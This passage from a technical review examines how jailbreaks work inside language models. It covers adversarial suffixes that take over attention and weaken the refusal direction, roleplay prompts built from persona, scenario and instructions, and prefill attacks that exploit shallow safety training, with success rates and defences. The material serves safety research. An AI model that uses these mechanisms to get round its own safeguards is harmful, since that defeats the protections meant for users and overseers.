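A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the request's hidden states. Any representation of harm in those states is the same with or without the suffix. The attack has to work on later tokens, including the last token of the user's message, which is now part of the suffix. A study that measures harmfulness at that last token may therefore find a drop even though the request's hidden states haven't changed.

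### The refusal signal drops

Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They gave the model each request in three versions: plain, with an adversarial suffix that works on this model, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix is a control, because adding any text changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt was very high for harmful requests with no suffix, and it stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

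Since this refusal direction may combine harmfulness with refusal, the drop doesn't show which of the two the suffix reduced. Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found a representation of harmfulness that adversarial suffixes did not significantly change. The two results are compatible if the suffix mainly affects refusal.

That evidence comes from one suffix in one small model, but the pattern holds on a much larger scale. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. They tried each suffix on 99 requests other than the one it targeted. They measured how far it lowered the hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction, and how far it moved the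 hidden state at right angles to that direction.

In all four models, suffixes that lowered the projection more were more likely to work. In a regression with this drop as the only predictor, a drop one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 in Llama-2-7B. When Ball and colleagues combined the measurements, the drop still predicted success in every model. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

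The plain request's alignment with the refusal direction also predicted success, and was the strongest predictor in Vicuna-13B. Together, these measurements explained 69% of the variance in success in Qwen2.5-3B but only 19% in Llama-3.2-1B. So a fall along the refusal direction is common to successful suffixes, but in some models it leaves much of their success unexplained. A regression also can't show that the fall causes the harmful answer.

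### The suffix displaces the request

To trace the refusal signal, Arditi and colleagues projected the output of each attention head in Qwen 1.8B onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these contributions, while random suffixes did not.

At the last token of the prompt, these heads normally attend mostly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix. This suggests that the heads that would otherwise bring evidence of harm to the end of the prompt collect information from the suffix instead. But Arditi and colleagues only observed the shift and didn't move the attention back to see whether the model would refuse.

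Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, took 1,000 successful suffix attacks on Gemma-2-2B and prevented different groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked the tokens that mark the start of the answer, but only occasionally when they blocked the tokens of the answer itself. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model writes its first word.

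The suffix does more than get the model to begin with a compliant word or phrase. If that were its only effect, blocking it would not stop attacks in which the opening was already supplied. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the answer to begin with "Sure" or with various filler tokens, and blocking still stopped nearly all the attacks. When they supplied a full agreeing opening, blocking stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

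The opposite test used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request. Copying attention's output at the answer-start tokens from the successful run into the failed run was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed. Extending the copy a few tokens into the answer helped slightly.

Disruption is a less plausible explanation here than in Kwon's patching experiment, where inserting almost any foreign state caused a refusal. Random disruption is unlikely to produce a detailed harmful answer. Unlike the blocking experiment, however, this one doesn't isolate the suffix's effect, because the copied states contain information that attention gathered from the whole prompt.

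#### Measuring the suffix's share

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the information reaching the last answer-start token comes from the suffix. In each layer, the vector that attention adds at this token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If Y is the whole vector and Yₛ is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 4/16, or 0.25. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

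Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In the upper half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, while the request's contribution shrank. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after about layer 15. They call this "hijacking".

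Some suffixes work on only a few requests, while the best in the collection worked on 20% to 60% of 741 harmful requests. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation between dominance and the number of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 for 350 suffixes in Gemma-2-2B (at layer 20) and 0.62 for 100 suffixes in Qwen2.5-1.5B (at layer 21).

The relationship also appeared when dominance was measured only in attacks that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. Still, the correlation was 0.55, so much of the variation in how widely suffixes work could come from other differences between them. Dominance in the first and last layers didn't predict how widely a suffix worked.

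#### Weakening the effect

If these attacks work because of strong attention to the suffix, weakening that attention should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took all the contributions from the user's message to the answer-start tokens and shrank the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require identifying the suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
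|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The starting rate is identical because the researchers built each test set so that 60% of its attacks had worked. It doesn't measure how often GCG normally succeeds. The final column counts only harmful answers and doesn't separate the rest into clear refusals and vague or useless answers.

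The models didn't start refusing everything. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 1 percentage point, and their win rates on a set of ordinary instructions fell by no more than 2.2 points. These side effects are much smaller than those of the steering experiments on roleplay by Chowdhury and colleagues, which made models refuse many harmless requests.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) found that existing defences that alter the user's message worked better when they restored more attention to the harmful request. It also found that attention to the request falls in other kinds of jailbreak, so GCG suffixes may differ from these in how completely they dominate the model's attention.

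### Does the refusal signal really disappear?

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined both hidden states and individual components in Llama-2-7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B, and Vicuna-1.5-7B and 13B under seven attacks, including GCG. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 under the title *JailbreakScope*.

The researchers trained three types of probe on harmful requests and harmless counterparts, such as how to steal personal information and how to protect it. One was a linear classifier, another compared distances to the centres of the two groups, and the third used the direction in which the hidden states varied most. In Llama-2-7B, all three were about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from around the tenth layer onward.

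The probes that He and colleagues interpret as measuring whether the model perceives harm seem to detect, at least partly, whether it is about to agree or refuse. Their interpretation is doubtful because the harmful training prompts are also the ones that the models refuse. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, where refusal tends to be visible. When the researchers translated two of the probe directions into words, one end gave "Sure" and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry".

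The probes classified most attacked prompts as harmless in the first ten or so layers, but their classifications in later layers varied by attack. In Llama-2-7B, they classified prompts that nest stories inside one another as harmless throughout, but prompts from two other methods as harmful again by the final layers. For one GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. This makes it unlikely that the refusal signal had vanished.

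#### Two heads under attack

The component analysis supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues measured how much the output of each attention head and MLP favoured a refusal word over an agreement word ("Sorry" over "Sure" in Llama-2-7B). One head stood out for promoting refusal of harmful requests and another for promoting agreement with harmless ones.

The table shows the activity of these heads under the GCG attack, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal activity on harmless ones.

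| Model | Agreement head, plain harmful request | Agreement head, with suffix | Refusal head, harmless request | Refusal head, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. Suffixes strengthened the agreement components in every model, but did not suppress the refusal components in every model. The refusal head was as active with the suffix as without it in Llama-2-7B, and nearly as active in Vicuna-7B. By contrast, the nested-story attack cut the refusal head's activity in Llama-2-7B to 0.10.

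The safety guidelines in the Llama-2 models' system prompt might have kept the refusal head active, but Vicuna's prompt has no such guidelines. Failed attacks may account for some of the activity, since GCG worked on only 24% of requests in Llama-2-7B and the researchers don't specify whether these averages exclude failures. But failures can't easily explain why the agreement head was also almost fully active.

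These results seem to conflict with the loss of refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B. Model differences alone don't explain the conflict, since Ball and colleagues found that a larger drop along the refusal direction predicted jailbreak success in Llama-2-7B too. A likely explanation is that one head is a poor measure of the total refusal signal, since refusal can depend on dozens of heads, as it does in OLMo-3-7B. A suffix could leave one late head active while suppressing many others.

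#### A correlation that is partly built in

He et al. then compared these measurements across prompts from all the attacks. The more an attack shifted activity from the refusal head to the agreement head, the more strongly the probe classified the prompt as harmless. The correlations ranged from 0.64 in Vicuna-7B to 0.79 in Llama-2-7B.

We should expect a correlation even if neither change causes the jailbreak. The heads add their output to the residual stream that the probe reads, and the researchers also used the probe directions to choose the words for identifying the heads. The correlation confirms that the measurements agree, but it is weak evidence that changes in these two heads cause the model to comply. He and colleagues warn that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe reads.

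### What happens as the model answers

Some attacked models answered immediately, while others apologised first and then gave the harmful answer. He et al. found that the prompts that led to these delayed answers got higher harmfulness scores from the probe than other prompts with a similar shift in head activity.

They also tracked the two heads and the probe token by token in Llama-2-7B. On a plain harmful request, the refusal head was very active early in the answer. Under the nested-story attack, its activity stayed low and the probe readings resembled those for a harmless request. Under AutoDAN, an attack whose example prompt gives the model an unrestricted persona, the refusal head was active while the model generated an apology. Its activity then faded, and the model began to comply.

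These trajectories show that a model can start a refusal and then abandon it, but they come from individual examples, so they can't establish how common each pattern is. Ben-Tov and colleagues saw the opposite order in some failed suffix attacks, where the model agreed to help and then refused.

### Which account fits suffixes?

Suffixes can't stop the model from registering harm at the request, but they could prevent information about the harm from reaching the answer-start tokens. This fits the second of the three accounts, in which the model registers the harm but doesn't start a refusal. That account has the best support.

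The causal evidence is strongest for the claim that suffixes act through the answer-start tokens. Blocking that route stops attacks, and copying what attention adds at those tokens usually makes failed attacks succeed. The suppression experiment also shows that a small number of strong attention links matter. So far, only observation and correlation support the more specific explanation that suffixes draw the attention of important heads away from the request and so weaken the refusal direction.

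The third account, in which something overrides the refusal, may also be partly right. The active agreement head and the competition between "Sure" and "Sorry" both suggest that suffixes push the model towards agreement as well as blocking evidence of harm. The dominance score can't separate these effects because it measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not its meaning. An experiment could separate them by restoring the request's contribution to its normal size while leaving the suffix's in place. If the model then refused, the missing information about harm would be the main problem. If it still complied, the push towards agreement would be strong enough on its own.

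A successful suffix attack differs from ordinary compliance in parts of the model. Activation along the refusal direction may match that of a harmless request, but the harm signal at the request is intact and the suffix has an unusually large influence on the answer-start tokens. GCG suffixes had an unusually large influence even compared with suffixes that strongly influenced those tokens on harmless requests. This influence alone is an imperfect sign of jailbroken compliance, though, because it also varied widely among suffix attacks that failed.

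## What changes inside when roleplay turns a refusal into an answer?

A roleplay attack leaves the harmful request in plain words and surrounds it with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues studied how such attacks affect Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

They wrote four roleplay texts, set in threat analysis, military intelligence, security testing and historical research. They inserted 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, into each text. Without roleplay, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of these requests, depending on the model and the collection. With roleplay, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

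To study how roleplay reverses refusals, the researchers kept only the requests that a model refused when asked plainly. They then split these into requests the model stopped refusing under roleplay and requests it still refused. The two groups were very uneven in size. With the threat-analysis text, Llama stopped refusing 453 AdvBench requests and still refused 4. Qwen3-14B, with its written reasoning switched off, no longer refused any. Some of the replies were vague or off topic, so a reversed refusal wasn't always a harmful answer.

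### Scoring the contrast between harmful and harmless

At each layer, Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference of means between the harmful requests and their matched harmless counterparts. Call it r for plain requests and d for the same requests inside a roleplay text. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means harmful and harmless requests differ as much along the original direction as they did without roleplay, and a score of 0 means they no longer differ along it. The researchers calculated one score from the request tokens and another from the answer-start tokens, using a separate r for each.

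Suppose at the start of the answer, plain harmful requests average (5, 6) and plain harmless ones average (2, 2). Then r is (3, 4), and r · r is 25. Inside the roleplay, the averages are (9, 3) and (7, 4), so d is (2, −1) and d · r is 6 − 4, or 2. The score is 2/25, or 0.08. The roleplay has moved both averages a long way, but the subtraction cancels any shift they share. If d were (4, 2) instead, the score would be 20/25, or 0.8.

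A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk, that it points in a different direction, or both. In the example, d is 45% as long as r and has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with it. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.18 gives 0.08 again.

These are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers and over the roleplay texts:

| Model | Request, refusal reversed | Request, refusal retained | Answer start, refusal reversed | Answer start, refusal retained |
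|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

At the request, most of the contrast remains whether or not the attack works. At the start of the answer, little of it remains when roleplay reverses the refusal (a score of roughly 0.1), but the score is only 0.26 to 0.30 even when the model still refuses. Most of the drop therefore occurs with roleplay in general, and only the difference between these two scores is associated with whether the model refuses.

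That gap is fairly robust. The researchers recalculated it with an r taken from separate requests and shared by both groups, and they left out roleplay texts with few retained refusals. Across three models, both collections and three cut-offs for group size, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 0.45, and all 18 confidence intervals excluded zero. The gap also seems to come mainly from the contrast at the answer start shrinking. In all 20 combinations of model, collection and text that had both groups, this contrast shrank more for reversed refusals than for retained ones, while its direction shifted more in only 13.

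The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-70B with the security-testing text. Averaged over all layers, the score for requests that went from refusal to harmful answer was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the answer start. Retained refusals scored 0.17 at the answer start. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched on, and with program-generated roleplay prompts.

### Does the score show a broken link?

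Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation", but they say they haven't identified a mechanism that transfers the signal. There are two reasons not to take the name literally.

Text placed after the request can't affect the request's hidden states, so the architecture guarantees part of the high score there. The setup also tends to lower the answer-start score. With plain requests, the model is about to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so r at the answer start includes the difference between refusing and answering as well as any difference in harmfulness. Once roleplay makes the model answer both, the difference between refusing and answering should disappear, whatever the cause.

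The low score is evidence that roleplay doesn't override a refusal that has already formed. If it did, the answer-start states should still separate harmful from harmless requests strongly. The score instead favours the account in which the model registers the harm but never starts to refuse. It's also possible that the model registers the harm at the request, then reinterprets the request as acceptable by the time it reaches the answer start.

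The comparison has another weakness in the Llama and Qwen models. Their plain prompts included a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and their roleplay prompts did not, so the roleplay wasn't the only difference. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so neither version had one, and Gemma's scores look much like the others. The system message therefore can't be the whole explanation in Gemma, but its effect in Llama and Qwen wasn't measured.

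### The parts of a roleplay work together

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each roleplay text into the persona, the scenario around the request, and the closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations, this time keeping the system-message policy the same throughout.

Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, plain requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only the roleplay persona raised this to 17.7%, only the scenario to 19.3%, and only the instructions to 26.4%. The scenario and instructions together raised it to 65.8%, a much larger increase than their separate increases combined, and all three parts raised it to 80.2%.

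Prompts with similar refusal rates could differ in how often they produced harmful answers. Persona with scenario and scenario with instructions had almost identical refusal rates (23.6% and 23.7%), but they produced harmful answers 50.5% and 65.8% of the time, respectively. These results depend partly on judgement calls. With Qwen3 included, the automated graders marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. Even if every uncertain or borderline label could be wrong in the least favourable way, combining the scenario and instructions would still produce harmful answers more often than either alone, but the claim that they amplify each other would no longer be secure.

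### Editing the answer-start states

To test whether restoring the weakened contrast would restore refusal, the researchers added r − d to the answer-start states of attacked requests, one layer at a time and at several strengths. At the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused 100% of the requests under all four roleplay texts. On AdvBench, the best settings produced refusal rates of 92.3% to 100% in Gemma-2-9B and 71.1% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-14B, the effect varied widely by roleplay text. Adding r − d raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security-testing text but by only 0.2 points for the military one.

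In the opposite test, they subtracted the component along r from plain harmful requests, and at best 96.8% of the requests in a group were no longer refused. The most effective settings in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 subtracted two to three times the component, which reverses it instead of removing it. The test therefore shows that reversing the component can stop a refusal, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of only removing it.

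Both sets of results probably overstate the effects, because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they used to compute them and picked out the strongest effects. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the repair reversed what the attack did, as Kwon's patching of forced openings showed.

A later experiment avoided the first problem by computing directions on one set of requests and testing them on 258 others. Here the researchers worked with one part of the roleplay at a time. To undo the scenario, for instance, they took the average answer-start state without the scenario, subtracted the average state with it, and added the difference to the attacked run. The table gives the changes in percentage points for prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona:

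| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The models in which the edit prevented the largest number of harmful answers also refused the largest number of harmless requests. We would expect this if the edit mostly pushed the model towards refusing, whatever the request.

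However, the Llama average combines very different results from neighbouring layers. At layer 13 (counting from zero), the edit cut harmful answers by 71 to 91 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 66. At layer 12, it cut harmful answers by only 25 to 31 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.2. So some of the effect may be specific to harmful requests, at least in this model.

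When the prompt also contained a persona, the same kind of edit had a smaller effect in most models. Undoing the scenario reduced harmful answers by only 14.1 points in Llama and had no clear effect in Qwen3. An internal change that explains why one version of a roleplay works may matter much less in another.

### Replacing the output of single components

Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B to find out which components carry the effect, with AdvBench requests and the security-testing text. They ran each request with and without one part of the roleplay, then copied only the output of chosen attention heads or MLPs at the answer-start tokens from one run into the other.

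They chose the components on one set of requests and fixed them before testing on 258 others. These are the changes in harmful answers when the copied outputs came from the run without the named part:

| Part of the roleplay | Outputs replaced | Change (points) | 95% interval | Two random groups of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three heads in layer 15 | −56.2 | −62.6 to −49.6 | +0.4 and +16.3 |
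| Instructions | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 | −39.3 to −27.5 | not applicable |
| Instructions | Three heads in layer 12 | −29.5 | −35.3 to −23.8 | +14.3 and +4.3 |

Two random groups with the same number of heads in the same layers did not reduce harmful answers. A third random group for the scenario reduced them by 37.2 points, but it included one of the three selected heads. Replacing the entire attention module's output in layer 15 also reduced harmful answers by 37.2 points, less than replacing the three heads alone, probably because other heads in that layer make harmful answers less likely.

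Copying in the opposite direction had smaller effects. When the researchers inserted the three scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers rose by 20.5 points. Doing the same with the instruction heads raised them by 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. So the attack often depends on these heads' outputs, but those outputs alone are seldom enough to produce a harmful answer.

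These edits hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests, so by that measure they look much more selective than steering. The test can't show that they preserve good answers, though, because the model gave so few good answers without them. With the scenario and instructions in place and no edit, only 14.3% of its answers to harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The grader also labelled 31.4% as harmful.

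At least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced which layers the researchers examined. The results confirm that the effects persist in a second set of requests, but they may overstate the effects' size.

#### Looking for a pathway

Three heads matter, but it isn't clear what they do. One idea was that the scenario heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. The researchers wrote prompts that differed only in this respect and copied the heads' outputs from the "carry out" versions, which the model always refused, into the "analyse" versions. The rate of harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two differently worded "analyse" prompts also lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25.0 in another. The heads are evidently sensitive to wording, and the experiment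 doesn't isolate a more specific function.

The researchers also tested whether the layer-10 MLP affects the answer through the three instruction heads in layer 12. On 32 requests, replacing the MLP's output reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' outputs reduced them by 34.4, and replacing both reduced them by 53.1. The MLP's effect stayed at 40.6 points when the researchers held the heads at their original outputs, though it should have weakened if the MLP worked through them. Similar tests on other components did no better than their controls, so the study identifies influential parts of the model but doesn't connect them into a complete pathway. It also doesn't establish whether these parts act through the contrast that the score measures.

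### Do continuation heads compete with safety heads?

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* studies attention heads that favour continuing the text and heads that favour refusing, using a simple forced-opening attack on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers found influential heads by copying the output of one head at a time between refused and attacked prompts, then switched off each influential head individually. They called a head a safety head if removing it helped the attack, and a continuation head if removing it hindered the attack.

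Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the attack worked on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The researchers then combined the two groups into a defence:

adjusted scores = normal scores + α × (scores with safety heads amplified − scores with continuation heads amplified)

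Here the scores are the model's preferences for the next token, and α sets the strength. On another set of harmful requests, the defence cut attack success from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B. With randomly chosen heads, attack success fell only to 30%.

This is good evidence that some heads help the attack and others hinder it. It is weaker evidence that continuing text competes with refusing, because the researchers named the heads for their effect on attack success. A "continuation head" could help an attack for reasons unrelated to continuing text. The models also wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, too few to tell whether many of the answers would have been useful.

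Safety heads may do different jobs in different models. In the reply inversion test, the model has to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm. Switching off the safety heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that these heads help detect harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching them off changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. We would expect this if the heads push the model towards words of refusal, because "No" is the wrong answer to a harmful request in this test.

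The researchers left tests of roleplay for future work. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, whose nested-story attack almost completely suppressed activity in the main refusal head in Llama-2-7B. In that case, the safety signal seems to have disappeared rather than been outweighed by a competing signal.

#### Heads that attacks suppress

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found a similar loss in some attention heads but not in others. The researchers measured how much each head in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, using several kinds of successful attack, including suffixes and persona prompts. About 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more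 under attack.

The words of the harmful request had similar effects on both groups of heads, but the attack text lowered the contribution of the early heads and raised that of the middle ones. This agrees with the roleplay account, in which the request still carries a harm signal and the surrounding text determines what happens to it. However, the researchers selected the middle group for being more active under attack, so that selection partly guarantees its persistence.

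To test the early heads, the researchers pushed the heads' outputs against the refusal direction on plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised the share of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Doing it to about 20 random heads raised the share to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively.

This seems to conflict with a result from Kwon, who switched off attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no small group that refusal depended on. Refusal stayed at 100% even when Kwon switched off a whole attention layer. But the two studies used different models, and Kwon removed the heads' contributions, while Yin and colleagues added a contribution that opposed refusal. A few heads can stop a refusal if they are pushed hard enough against it, even in a model that would still refuse without them.

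The choice of intervention matters in other studies too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved harmless behaviour, but scaling the same heads up or down had weak and inconsistent effects. In *ASGuard* (2025), which studies jailbreaks that rewrite requests in the past tense, rescaling selected heads cut attack success from 42% to 13%, but rescaling random heads also cut it to 25%.

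### Is the persona itself the cause?

A roleplay attack asks the model to be someone else, so the change of character might itself suppress refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B with a compliant-persona direction added at layer 20, instead of using roleplay prompts. The model's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the resulting answers were degenerate text.

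In their headline result, removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, but they had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it simply cancels the steering. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test. This restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left refusal at 1.6%, so later layers respond to the persona direction. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18, which suggests that the steering did more than subtract the refusal direction.

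*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines an actual roleplay prompt. Attack success was 38.0% after amplifying the refusal direction, 79.5% after suppressing the persona direction, and 17.5% after doing both. The two directions pointed in opposing ways in the non-transformer models but in similar ways in transformers, so the need for both edits may not carry over to transformers such as Llama and Qwen.

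In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three larger transformers, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, then subtracted its average hidden state in character from its average hidden state when answering as its usual self. The resulting direction measures how close the model is to its default assistant persona.

Persona attacks drew harmful answers from these models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers, mostly by making the models engage with the question but redirect it to something harmless, rather than refuse. In Qwen and Llama, the researchers also tried a gentler edit that raises the hidden state to a typical value along the direction only when it falls below that value. This cut harmful answers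 by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

A change of persona contributes to roleplay attacks, and undoing it can prevent harm in a different way than restoring refusal does. But a change of persona is a poor sign of a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues found that playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far from its default persona, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

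## Why does a forced opening phrase lead to compliance?

The most direct way to force an opening is to write it into the model's turn, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can do. Anthropic calls this a prefill in its developer documentation and describes it as a way to constrain part of an answer. Some of its models don't support prefills and return an error.

Prefilling a model's reply to a harmful request with a few words of agreement is often enough to get an answer. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). They got harmful answers from every model, and larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

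A prefill comes after the request and the answer-start tokens, so it leaves the hidden states at both unchanged, including any refusal signal. If the model refuses the request without a prefill, it still predicts a refusal at the last answer-start token, but the software discards that prediction and inserts the attacker's words. In the invented coordinates from the first section, the state at that token is still (8, 8). Asking for an opening in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4, is different because the instruction can change the hidden states at the answer-start tokens.

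For requests that a model would otherwise refuse, the architecture therefore means that a prefill can't hide the harm or stop a refusal from starting. Every new token can still attend to the request, and the model could decline after its forced agreement. Only experiments, not the architecture, can show why it rarely does.

### Safety training changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it became the standard explanation for why a forced opening phrase leads to compliance.

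Some of their evidence comes from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can learn from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

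To find out whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to chat models and their base versions, and compared the two models' predictions at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability that the next token is w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the next token can only be a word of refusal or a word of agreement. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the models agree, D is 0. In the Llama and Gemma models, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

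Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first 40. They then trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, which cut the rate with 40 tokens supplied to 4.5%.

Longer prefills can still defeat this kind of training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested 500-token prefills on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been trained in the same way. It refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the collection, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

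#### Why the training stays shallow

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a forced opening phrase leads to compliance because a model trained to refuse learns mostly from the start of the refusal. A model learns most from the tokens it predicts badly. Under the standard training loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.99. Later in the refusal, the next word may have a probability of 0.95, which reduces the gradient to 0.05.

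Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model. If the model gives each later token in its training answers a probability above 1 − ε, then its probabilities at those positions change with its weights at a rate below

C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores of possible tokens. When ε is small, training can barely change the later part of the answer.

Real answers are less predictable. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. That makes ε about 0.5 and √(2ε) about 1, so the formula no longer guarantees small changes. The measurements support the general idea, but the proof doesn't establish that it holds for these models.

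The shallow account is still current, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established. But it mainly describes the text that models produce. It leaves open what happens inside the model to the evidence of harm, which Kwon's July 2026 study examines.

### The harm signal is strong and the model answers anyway

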